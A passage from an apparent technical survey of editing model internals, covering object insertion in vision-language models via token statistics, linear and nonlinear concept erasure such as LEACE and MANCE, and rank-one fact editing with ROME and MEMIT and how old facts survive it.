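| Gaussian draws with the real mean and covariance | 52.7% | 38.9% |
| Real tokens from four different target objects | 59.3% | 36.8% |
| One real target object | 50.0% | 37.8% |

The Gaussian draws contain no real token, but they insert the target about as often as a real object does. With 150 photographs, the test can rule out a difference of more than about ten percentage points, but not a smaller one.

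Shuffling destroys every relation between the numbers, including their covariance, so a relation other than covariance might explain the jump from 20.0% to 52.7%. Bhattacharjee tested this by changing the shape of the distribution while keeping its mean and covariance fixed. One of the distributions allowed only 16 different tokens. The injection rate ranged from 54.0% to 62.0%, compared with 60.0% for Gaussian draws in the same run.

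The arrangement of the tokens hardly matters either. Moving a real object's tokens around inside the box changed the result on 17 of 286 photographs in one direction and on 14 in the other. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports the same for objects already in the picture, where shuffling an object's tokens barely changed three models' ability to name it. A model therefore seems able to name a giraffe from a collection of suitable tokens, however they are arranged.

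### A giraffe in 20 kilobytes

If the mean and covariance are enough, an editor can compute them in advance and needs no photograph of a giraffe when making the edit. Bhattacharjee estimated them from up to 12 photographs per object. The full covariance matrix would be large, so the stored version keeps only the directions along which the tokens vary most. With four directions, v_1 to v_4, and variances λ_1 to λ_4 along them, a new token is

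x = μ + Σ_k z_k √λ_k v_k

where the z_k are independent draws from a standard bell curve. This "rank-4 Gaussian" takes up five lists of 1,024 numbers, or 20 kilobytes.

It inserted the target in 59.3% of captions, compared with 50.0% for the single real object. The stored mean alone inserted it in only 2.0%; the earlier 6.7% was for the mean of one particular object. Using two directions gave 54.7% and eight gave 62.7%, but using more than eight didn't help further. The method probably beat the real object because pooling several photographs averages out the peculiarities of any one giraffe. When Bhattacharjee estimated the statistics from a single photograph, injection fell to 42.7%.

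To see what the covariance contributes, Bhattacharjee kept the target's mean and varied what surrounded it:

| Variation around the target's mean | Target named |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Equal random noise in all directions | 13.3% |
| Covariance shared by all 73 objects | 36.0–44.7% |
| The target's own covariance | 54.7–62.7% |

The ranges cover runs with different numbers of stored directions. The shared covariance contains nothing specific to giraffes, yet it raises injection from 2% to around 40%. Bhattacharjee concludes that variation typical of objects makes the mean readable to the language model, and that the target's own covariance adds information about which object it is. When the mean came from one object and the covariance from another, the model named the covariance's object in 35.3% of captions and the mean's object in 22.7%. When the two objects swapped roles, the model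 still named the covariance's object more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

This explanation is more specific than the contrast between coverage and specificity that Birardi and Paulo drew for language models. It also fits linear erasure theory, in which information can survive in the covariance after an edit has made the means equal. But it doesn't perfectly predict how other methods rank. AdaIN and WCT, two techniques from image stylisation, copy some of the target's covariance. AdaIN copies only the variances and inserted the target in 18.0% of captions, while WCT approximates the full matrix and did so in 30.7%. The text-derived direction copies none of the covariance, yet it reached 32.0%. One possible reason is that adding a direction preserves the variation of the truck's tokens, and the experiment with shared covariance shows that variation from other objects helps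 a great deal.

### What the removal rate hides

To remove an object, Bhattacharjee grouped visual activations into about 230 clusters, found the cluster most over-represented in the source object's box, and deleted its direction from the tokens there. This removed the object from 39.3% of captions. A random direction of matched size removed it from 0.7%, so an arbitrary disturbance rarely makes this model drop an object. Gong and colleagues' random directions also had little effect.

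Deleting the direction of the overall average activation, which has no particular connection with trucks, gave the highest removal rate. The source disappeared from 86.0% of captions, but retention was 14.1%, so most of the description was lost with it. Retention can fall suddenly as an edit gets stronger. At its best strength, the text-derived direction removed the source from 54.7% of captions with 41.4% retention, but at twice that strength retention was 5.0%.

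Retention can mislead too, because an edit that does nothing leaves the caption unchanged and scores highly. A successful edit should change the caption, since a street with giraffes on it needs a different description. To measure how much change to expect, Bhattacharjee cropped the target from another photograph and pasted it into the picture itself. Retention was 35.1%, slightly below the 37.6% for the rank-4 Gaussian, so the Gaussian's low figure is weak evidence of damage. The share of other labelled objects that the caption still mentions is more informative. It was 61% after the Gaussian edit, 63% after pasting in a real object, and 81% after the repeated mean edit.

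The Gaussian's lead over the text-derived direction varied with retention. When Bhattacharjee wrote the Gaussian into only half of the tokens in the box, injection was 31.3% and retention was 54.3%, almost the same as for the text-derived direction. With gentler edits that retained about 64% of the caption, the Gaussian was ahead again, with 24.0% injection against 12.7%.

Removal isn't always easy. Jiang and colleagues applied the text-derived direction to all of LLaVA's visual tokens and removed 86.0% of the objects the model had hallucinated, but only 6.9% of those actually in the picture. In Bhattacharjee's experiments, the Gaussian inserted objects slightly more often than the best object-specific direction removed them. So the asymmetry mainly concerns what a single direction can achieve.

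### Both objects at once

A caption can leave out an object even when the model would answer "yes" if asked whether it is there. Bhattacharjee therefore asked the model about the target, the source and an unrelated object that was not in the picture. The table gives the share of photographs for which the model answered "yes" for each object.

| Question | Target, before edit | Target, after | Unrelated object, after | Source, after |
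|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the image? | 2.0% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 50.0% |
| List every object | 1.3% | 64.7% | 3.3% | 46.0% |
| Source, target, both or neither? | 2.0% | 80.0% | 2.7% | 53.3% |

On the yes/no question, the model said yes to the target and no to the unrelated object for 122 photographs, and it never did the reverse. The edit therefore did not simply make the model say yes to everything.

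After the edit, the model still affirmed the source object in 50.0% of cases, down from 98.7% before it. It affirmed the giraffe in 88.0%, so it must have affirmed both objects on at least 38% of the photographs. The captions show a milder version of this overlap. The Gaussian's injection rate was 59.3% but its full-replacement rate was 43.3%, so about a quarter of the captions with a giraffe also kept the source object.

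The edit overwrote every token in the box, but CLIP's patches exchange information before the edit, so traces of the truck can end up outside the box. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens with an average token, LLaVA's 7B version still listed the object in 19.4% of cases, down from 58.1%. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered this to 11.3%. Replacing 8% of the tokens at random, as many as the object covered, left it at 56.6%. Neo and colleagues found that a similar edit removed the object from a third of the model's descriptions but changed only 15% of its yes/no answers, so captions can make removal look more complete than it is.

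Insertion depends much less than removal on where the edit is made. Writing the Gaussian into a central square of the same area as the object's box gave 52.0% injection, compared with 58.7% for the box. Full replacement fell from 42.0% to 17.3% because the square often missed the source. Overwriting all 576 tokens raised injection to 68.0% but lowered retention to 1.9%, so the model described almost nothing except the target.

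It is less clear whether the target is fully installed. Bhattacharjee asked what colour the inserted object was, and the model always named one. But it also named a colour for the unrelated object, whose presence it had just denied, so these answers are not evidence that the target was installed. The captions are better evidence. Among those that named the target, human raters judged that 94% placed it in the photographed scene and 83% gave it a plausible number, appearance and position. For transplanted real objects, the second figure was 59%, perhaps because those objects bring along details from their original photograph.

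### Other objects, encoders and training

The success rate varies widely between objects. When asked yes/no questions, the edited model answered yes for every inserted airplane, banana and bear, but never for an inserted chair, dining table or spoon. Bhattacharjee suggests that thin implements cover too few image patches and that the statistics of large furniture may resemble those of the background. All the concepts tested were objects, so the results provide little evidence about moods or actions. With the same settings, the method also worked on 50 new kinds of object from another dataset, LVIS. The injection rate was 56.0%, compared with 48.3% for a real object.

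The same stored statistics worked with three language models that share the CLIP encoder. Two models with other encoders needed new statistics and more directions. On LLaVA-OneVision, four directions gave 30.0% and sixteen gave 38.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL, they gave 30.0% and 46.7%. A transplanted real object gave 34.7% on both, so these models also need variation, but insertion is harder on them with any of the methods.

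Training can make a single direction enough to remove or replace an object. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a projector so that visual tokens would match the features a language model uses for text. They then removed an object by subtracting one direction from its tokens, or replaced it by adding the direction of another object. With the DINOv2 encoder, replacement succeeded without invented details in 59 of 100 pictures and removal in 47. Counting answers with invented details, removal succeeded in 96 and replacement in 87. After a subtraction, the model fills the gap with something plausible. When they removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

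Both the training and the encoder mattered. Without the special training, adding a direction replaced the object in only 3 of 100 pictures. With the training but CLIP as the encoder, it did so in 11. Kravets and colleagues also found that CLIP tends to put information about an object in tokens outside the object's location. The token that responded most strongly to an object lay inside that object's box 20% of the time with CLIP and 93% of the time with DINOv2. Bhattacharjee's covariance requirement may therefore hold mainly for models that have not been trained to be edited.

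Covariance between tokens can't be the only reason insertion is hard. *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (Son, Choi and colleagues, 2026) represented each object in aerial photographs by a single token, so there was no variation between tokens within an object. Son and colleagues trained a projector on examples of edits and measured how much deleting or adding a token changed the probability of "yes" when the model was asked about the object. They then subtracted the effect of a placebo edit, such as adding an object of another kind. The response to deletion generally carried over, though more weakly, to kinds of object left out of the edit training. Adding an object raised the probability by 0.122 more than the placebo for kinds included in the training, but by only 0.022 for the others, which is indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that deletion and movement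 can rely on class information in the existing tokens, whereas addition requires the model to learn to treat a new token as evidence that the object is there.

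## Erasing a property from a model's representations

Saying that an edit erases a property is a stronger claim than saying it removes the property in one of the ways described so far, and the claim is always relative to a set of tests. Research on concept erasure in the strict sense tests whether classifiers can predict the property from the edited activations, regardless of what the model writes. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses it to mean changing a model's weights until the model can no longer answer questions about a topic such as Harry Potter.

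Much of the research on strict erasure uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short web biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. Researchers try to remove gender from the model's activations for a biography while keeping the profession readable, so that a tool for sorting job applicants, for example, could not use gender.

Erasure succeeds against a class of classifiers when none of them can predict the property from the activations better than the best constant guess. For example, if 54% of the biographies in a dataset are about men, a classifier can be right 54% of the time by always answering "man", without using the activations.

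### Equal means

A linear classifier computes a score b + w·x from an activation x. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that such classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a property if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for all convex losses, meaning those where the penalty for an average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties.

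Suppose the class means are equal. With L for the loss and y for the class,

E[L(b + w·x, y)] ≥ E[L(b + w·E[x | y], y)] = E[L(b + w·E[x], y)]

The inequality holds because averaging the scores within a class cannot raise a convex loss, and the equality holds because every class has the same mean. The score on the right no longer depends on x, so it is a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, the derivative of the usual training loss (cross-entropy) with respect to w is not zero at the best constant guess, so some small change in w gives a better classifier.

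Equal means also amount to zero covariance between the activation and the class label, since

Cov(x_i, y_j) = P(y = j) · (E[x_i | y = j] − E[x_i])

where y_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else.

### The smallest edit that equalises them

Replacing every activation with zero would make the means equal and destroy everything else. LEACE therefore looks for the map of the form r(x) = Ax + b that equalises the means while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by the average of |r(x) − x|². Such a map multiplies the covariance between activation and label, Σ_xy, by A, so the condition is AΣ_xy = 0. The solution is

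r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Subtracting the mean E[x] centres the activation. The whitening matrix W, which is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, rescales the activations so that all directions have variance 1 and none are correlated. P keeps only the part that lies in the span of the columns of WΣ_xy, the directions in which the whitened activation correlates with the label. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. With two classes, there is only one direction to remove.

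*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that ordinary ablation of the difference between the class means is a special case of LEACE. Ablation is the best edit when activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so LEACE equalises their class means with a smaller change than ablation does.

### Two classes in two dimensions

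Suppose two men's and two women's biographies have activations of two numbers each, and the editor tries three different edits:

| Biography | Original | LEACE | Men shifted | Men shifted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | (2, 4) | (5, 4) | (8, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Man B | (2, 6) | (5, 6) | (8, 6) | (8, 8) |
| Woman A | (8, 2) | (5, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |
| Woman B | (8, 8) | (5, 8) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |

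The men's mean is (2, 5), the women's is (8, 5) and the overall mean is (5, 5). The two numbers are uncorrelated and the group means differ only in the first number, so the whitening cancels out and LEACE sets the first number to its average, 5.

The erased value, 5, is halfway between the two classes' values, 2 and 8, and no biography had it before the edit. If the model's later layers received only 2 and 8 in training, nothing in that training determines what they do with 5. Erasure has no target class, so it gives no reason to expect the model to write "she" where it used to write "he".

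To give the men's activations the same mean as the women's, the editor adds the difference between the means, (6, 0), to the men's activations only. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that this shift is the smallest affine edit of one class that gives it the other's mean. Unlike LEACE, this edit requires a target mean and a way to tell which activations to move.

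Neither edit hides gender from a nonlinear classifier. After either edit, each man's second number is 1 away from 5 and each woman's is 3 away, so the rule "more than 2 away from 5 means a woman" classifies all four people correctly. As with the giraffe's visual tokens, the means don't contain all the information.

Singh and colleagues therefore also derive an edit that matches the covariances. It maps a man's activation x to A(x − μ_m) + μ_w, where μ_m and μ_w are the class means and

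A = Σ_m^(−1/2) (Σ_m^(1/2) Σ_w Σ_m^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_m^(−1/2)

Σ_m and Σ_w are the covariance matrices of the two classes. For a single number, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example, that ratio is 3 for the second number, so 4 becomes 2 and 6 becomes 8, and the men's activations match the women's.

### Erasing parts of speech from language models

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They erased this information from the input to every layer of several open models. They fitted the edits in order from the bottom layer up, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from every layer.

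The table gives the models' prediction loss on ordinary text in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
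| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. Their control supports this less strongly than it appears to, because it removes the same number of random directions but doesn't match the size of the edit. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a few random directions contain very little of an activation, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more. A fairer control would move the activations as far as the original edit does.

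The results for SAL also suggest that erasure can damage more than the target property. SAL and LEACE both remove the linear part-of-speech information, but SAL raises the loss on LLaMA 7B about two and a half times as much, so most of its effect comes from other damage. Some of LEACE's effect may too. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the token-frequency predictor, which doesn't use part-of-speech information either. A model that had lost only that information should still do better than the predictor, so the edits seem to have damaged these models in other ways as well.

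### What survives once the means are equal

Men's and women's biographies can have the same mean activations overall but different means within a profession. Belrose and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict professions and measured how much more often it recognised, for example, nurses of one gender than of the other. Erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and equalises the means within each category of the task.

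*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that a linear score can still rank the classes after their means are equal. Suppose there are four men and four women, and after erasure the men all have the value 5, while the women have 4, 4, 4 and 8. Both means are 5, so no linear classifier can use the value to reduce a convex loss. But a randomly chosen woman scores below a man three times out of four, and the threshold "below 4.5 means a woman" classifies seven of the eight people correctly. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss.

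Nonlinear classifiers recover much more of an erased property than linear ones do. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure on 13 language models and three properties: a person's gender, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. After each edit, they trained a new nonlinear classifier, or probe, and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. After LEACE, the probe was still about 18 points above that baseline on average. Linear methods had already removed sycophancy, so the average for gender and safety alone must be higher. Removing the two directions in which the classes' covariances differed most reduced the gap to about 9 points.

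Their own method, MANCE, edits in small steps:

1. It trains a nonlinear probe and finds the direction in which each activation would most change the probe's prediction.
2. It looks up the nearest unedited activations and keeps only the part of that direction along which these neighbours vary.
3. It removes some of the activation along what is left, moving it by no more than a fraction of the distance to its neighbours.

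The method trains a new probe after every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The second step is meant to keep edited activations in the region where real ones lie, which avoids values like the 5 in the example. This step made a large difference. When Avitan and colleagues left it out and used one fixed step size, the probe stayed 6 to 10 points above the baseline in the cases that met their limits on side damage.

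The best version, which applies LEACE and the covariance step first, reduced the average excess over chance to zero when accuracy for a second property, such as profession, was allowed to drop by up to 3 points. It met that limit in 37 of 39 cases. Gender was the hardest property, presumably because it correlates with profession. The method reached chance on 3 of 13 models when the allowed drop was 1 point, and on 12 when it was 5 points.

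These figures come from one kind of probe, and Avitan and colleagues say the figures don't guarantee that the property is unrecoverable. The researchers also chose the best editing round using the same test data they report, which slightly favours methods with many rounds. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that a general guarantee against nonlinear classifiers can't be achieved without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

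### Erasure and steering on the same task

Singh and colleagues directly compared erasure with steering. They edited a model's activations for biographies in different ways, trained a new profession classifier after each edit, and measured the gap between genders.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Shift men to the women's mean | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
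| Match mean and covariance | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

Erasing gender had almost the same effect as shifting everyone to "woman". The two-dimensional example suggests why. The first number becomes 5 for everyone after LEACE and 8 for everyone after the shift, so a classifier trained afterwards can't learn anything from it. The difference between 5 and 8 matters only for components trained before the edit, such as the remaining layers of a language model, for which 8 means "woman" and 5 means nothing in particular.

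Singh and colleagues argue that erasure is the wrong tool for reducing toxic text, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text cannot use that distinction to avoid toxic text, and might even write more of it. They did not test this prediction, since their generation experiment included only steering. In that experiment, on GPT-2 Large, shifting the mean reduced the rate of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariance as well reduced it to 9%.

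Gaintseva and colleagues erase or switch a concept by changing how many times they subtract its part of the activation. Subtracting it once erases the concept, while subtracting it twice reflects the activation to the other side of the average. In the example, the reflection takes 2 to 8 and 8 to 2 because the classes are equally large. If three quarters of the biographies were about men, the average would be 3.5 and the reflection would take the men from 2 only to 5.

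A reflection also works in both directions, so when Gaintseva and colleagues used it to replace horses with motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, requests for a motorcycle produced horses. Their method, MidSteer, avoids this by giving the edited activations the same covariance with the source label that the original ones had with the target label. It turned horses into motorcycles and left motorcycles unchanged. The target was harder to add with a more abstract pair. Steering Llama 2 from toxicity to helpfulness lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117.

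### From the erased value to the other class

Erasure can also be a step in moving an activation from one class to another. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) gives each class its own reversible map into a shared distribution. In the example, each map could subtract 5 from the second number and divide the result by the class's standard deviation. Man A and Woman A would then both be at −1. Reversing the women's map would move Man A to Woman A's position, and reversing the men's map would return him to his own. The editor has to specify the class, because −1 is the same for both.

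Saillenfest tested the conversion on 628 short biographies, using a separate model to turn the edited activations back into text. The table shows the share of gendered words, such as "she" and "his", that had the intended gender, and the BLEU score, a standard measure of how much the text overlaps with a correctly rewritten biography.

| Edit | Intended gender | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 46% | 61.0 |
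| Mean and covariance matching | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| No edit, correctly rewritten biography as input | 98% | 78.7 |

The weaker edits often changed the gender only partly, as in "He received her BA in Mathematics Education". MUtE changed both pronouns in that sentence but also changed Mercyhurst College's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Saillenfest attributes the other methods' higher overlap to their changing too little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rewritten biographies score best on both measures. Much of what MUtE changed had nothing to do with gender.

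### One decoder for erasing and steering

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of networks to do both jobs. An encoder e turns the activation x into a code z = e(x), and a decoder d rebuilds the activation from the code and the class c. Training minimises

|x − d(z, c)|² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the data. HSIC measures statistical dependence of any kind, linear or not, and λ sets its weight. Since the decoder receives the class separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The code is the erased representation, and decoding it with another class c′ converts the activation.

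Simai and colleagues prove that d(e(x), c′) is exactly the activation the same input would have had with class c′, under these conditions:

- The activation is a one-to-one function of the class and of everything else about the input, u.
- u is statistically independent of the class.
- The decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly, and the code is independent of the class.
- No reshuffling of the values of u leaves their probabilities unchanged.

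The last condition is stricter than it sounds. In the two-dimensional example, each class has two equally likely members, so pairing Man A with Woman B fits the data as well as pairing him with Woman A. A decoder could therefore satisfy all the other conditions and still convert him to the wrong woman. The proof assumes that u is discrete, like the roll of a die. The condition always fails for continuous quantities. For instance, a bell curve looks the same when flipped left to right.

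Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They drew u from a bell curve, so the last condition failed, yet the conversions were nearly exact, with a squared error of 0.011 compared with 1.53 without conversion. But the artificial activations contained u unchanged among their entries, which made the right pairing easy to learn. The error rose to 0.206 as they made the class depend more and more on u. Every conversion still passed a classifier test, so such a test can miss a nineteenfold increase in error.

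The independence conditions hold only roughly on real activations. A probe predicted gender from the codes for BERT with about 56% accuracy, close to the 54% it would get by always guessing "man", but its accuracy was about 63% for a Llama model. In a set of toxicity test prompts, half of them toxic, the topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, so no edit could make the two independent without losing some information about the topic.

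Imperfect reconstruction did the most harm. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's final activations with decoded ones at every token, perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original class did similar damage, so the steering was not the cause.

A single replacement worked much better. On Llama 2 7B, researchers converted the activation at the end of a biography and checked whether the model's next word favoured the target gender. They then trained new probes to recover the original gender and the profession.

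| Edit | Next word favours target | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Shift of the mean | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Decoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The shift usually changed the next word to the target gender, but it also made the biography's original gender easier to recover, probably because the shift depends on that gender and so leaves a trace of it. Only the decoder both introduced the target gender and removed most of the information about the original one, though it also removed some information about the profession.

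To generate longer text, Simai and colleagues add only the difference between two decodings to the original activation:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Reconstruction errors that the two decodings share cancel out. With β = 1, perplexity on the biographies was 2.46, compared with 2.28 without an edit and 8.97 with full replacement. The continuations contained 39 words of the target gender, compared with only 8 under full replacement, and neither method produced any words of the original gender. On the toxicity prompts, the decoder had only a small advantage over simpler steering. At about the same closeness to the prompt's topic, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with the decoder and to 0.078 with mean and covariance matching. But the sum still includes the original activation h, so the proof that the code contains nothing about the class doesn't apply to the edited activation.

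## Overwriting a fact in a model's weights

Edits that replace a stored fact tend to fail in the opposite way. Suppose researchers change a model's weights so that it completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The model will nearly always give the new answer to that prompt. But the old fact usually survives in the model, which often fails to give the new answer when asked about the discovery in a different way.

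### A layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which dates from 2022. It changes a single matrix in one MLP block. The block multiplies its input by a first matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a list of numbers k. It then multiplies k by a second matrix, W, to produce its output:

v = Wk

ROME treats k as a key and v as the value stored under it. At the last token of "Marie Curie", the key identifies the person, and the value is the information the layer adds about her, including that she discovered radium. To change the fact, the editor alters W so the same key returns a different value.

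Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject after several random openings and average the keys. This gives k*.
2. Add an adjustable vector to the block's output at that token, and tune it until the model predicts "krypton". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Marie Curie is a" close to the original. The output plus the tuned vector is v*.
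3. Change W so that k* returns v*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia. If the editor changes W by Δ, the output for a key k moves by Δk, and the average squared movement is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Making this as small as possible, subject to Δk* = v* − Wk*, gives

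Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying both sides by k* cancels the fraction and leaves Ŵk* = v*. The method gets its name from the added term, which is a column multiplied by a row and so has rank one.

### What the update leaves alone

Suppose each value has two numbers, the support for "radium" and the support for "krypton". The rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the key for "Marie Curie" is k* = (1, 2), so Wk* = (2, 0) and the layer supports radium. Let the rows of C be (1, 0) and (0, 4), which means that the second number in ordinary keys is typically twice as large as the first. The editor wants v* = (0, 2). Then

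k*ᵀC⁻¹ = (1, 0.5), k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1 + 1 = 2, and v* − Wk* = (−2, 2)

The added matrix has the rows (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), so the rows of Ŵ are (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). Suppose two other prompts lead to the same fact through different keys, perhaps because they describe Curie without naming her.

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the edited key | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (1, −2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
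| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The edit fully replaces the value for its own key, leaves the second key's value unchanged, and moves the third halfway. In general, it moves the output for a key k by the fraction k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) of the full change. Using C protects other facts; without it, the second key would return (3.2, −1.2). But the formula treats a second route to the same fact like an unrelated fact, so it protects the old answer there too.

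ROME also edits the MLP block in only one layer. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that several consecutive blocks typically matter for a fact. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over a few neighbouring layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

### Replacing a fact and erasing one

ROME's developers used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. This method adds noise to the subject's representation until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer comes back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers this method identifies are the best ones to edit. They found almost no relationship between a layer's causal tracing results and how well editing that layer worked.

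One possible explanation was that tracing finds where a fact is stored, which might matter more for erasing it than for writing a new one. The researchers therefore tested fact erasure, which only lowers the probability of the true answer, separately from replacement, which raises the probability of a new one. They also tested tasks closer to tracing itself, such as "fact forcing", in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing was hardly more useful for any of these tasks. In a regression that already included the edited layer, adding the tracing results raised the share of variation explained (R²) by at most 0.03.

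Wang and Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case in which the best possible edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the fact.

Old facts survive partly because replacing a fact is a different objective from removing it. Replacement succeeds once the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the chosen prompt. If the new answer has a probability of 99%, the old one has at most 1%, even if everything that produced it is still in the model.

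### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old facts by disabling parts of the edited matrix. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry. A zero switches a weight off but can't restore its value from before the edit. So if masking brings "radium" back, the edited model must still contain what it needs to produce that answer.

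They trained one mask on many edits at once, 3,000 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while switching off few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They then applied the same mask to edits of other facts, and counted an edit as reversed if the old answer was again more probable than the new one. Before masking, the old answer was more probable for at most 7.2% of edits, and usually for fewer than 2%.

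| Method | Model | Weights switched off in the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Unseen edits with the original top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
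| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

A mask can't contain facts it was never trained on, so the results for unseen edits are strong evidence that the old facts survive. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama for kinds of facts absent from its training, such as a new type of relation.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to attention. They measured how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution 35 times larger than normal, and attention blocks in later layers copied this signal forward. Later MLP blocks behaved much as they had for the original fact. The mask removed the surge in attention and left those MLP blocks mostly unchanged. On this account, the old fact remains in the weights, but the edit's stronger signal overrides it.

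To test whether edits need the masked weights, the researchers kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. Some of the drop may also come from disabling part of the layer, regardless of which weights were masked. The researchers could have measured this effect with a random mask of the same size.

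The large signal can damage the model too. ROME edits raised the average perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, and one edit raised it to more than 21 million. The mask lowered the average to 25.7 and that extreme case to 55. MEMIT barely affected perplexity on GPT-2 XL, yet its edits were about as easy to reverse, so the old fact can survive without this kind of damage.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reverse some edits and keep the rest. The method splits the edited matrix into components and changes the largest ones, where earlier research had found most of the edited information. Deleting these components removes good edits along with bad ones. When they were deleted from a GPT-2 XL model edited with ROME, the model matched its edited version on only 21% of the facts that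 were supposed to stay edited. Shrinking selected entries within the components instead raised this to 74%. The method uses only the edited model, without the original weights or a record of the edits.

### Recovering old answers through the input

Reversing an edit by masking requires access to the weights, and someone with that access could also retrain the model. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) change only the input. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 adjustable vectors before the question, where the model would normally receive the vectors for words. They tune these vectors on 1,000 edited facts to bring back the old answers, then use the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts.

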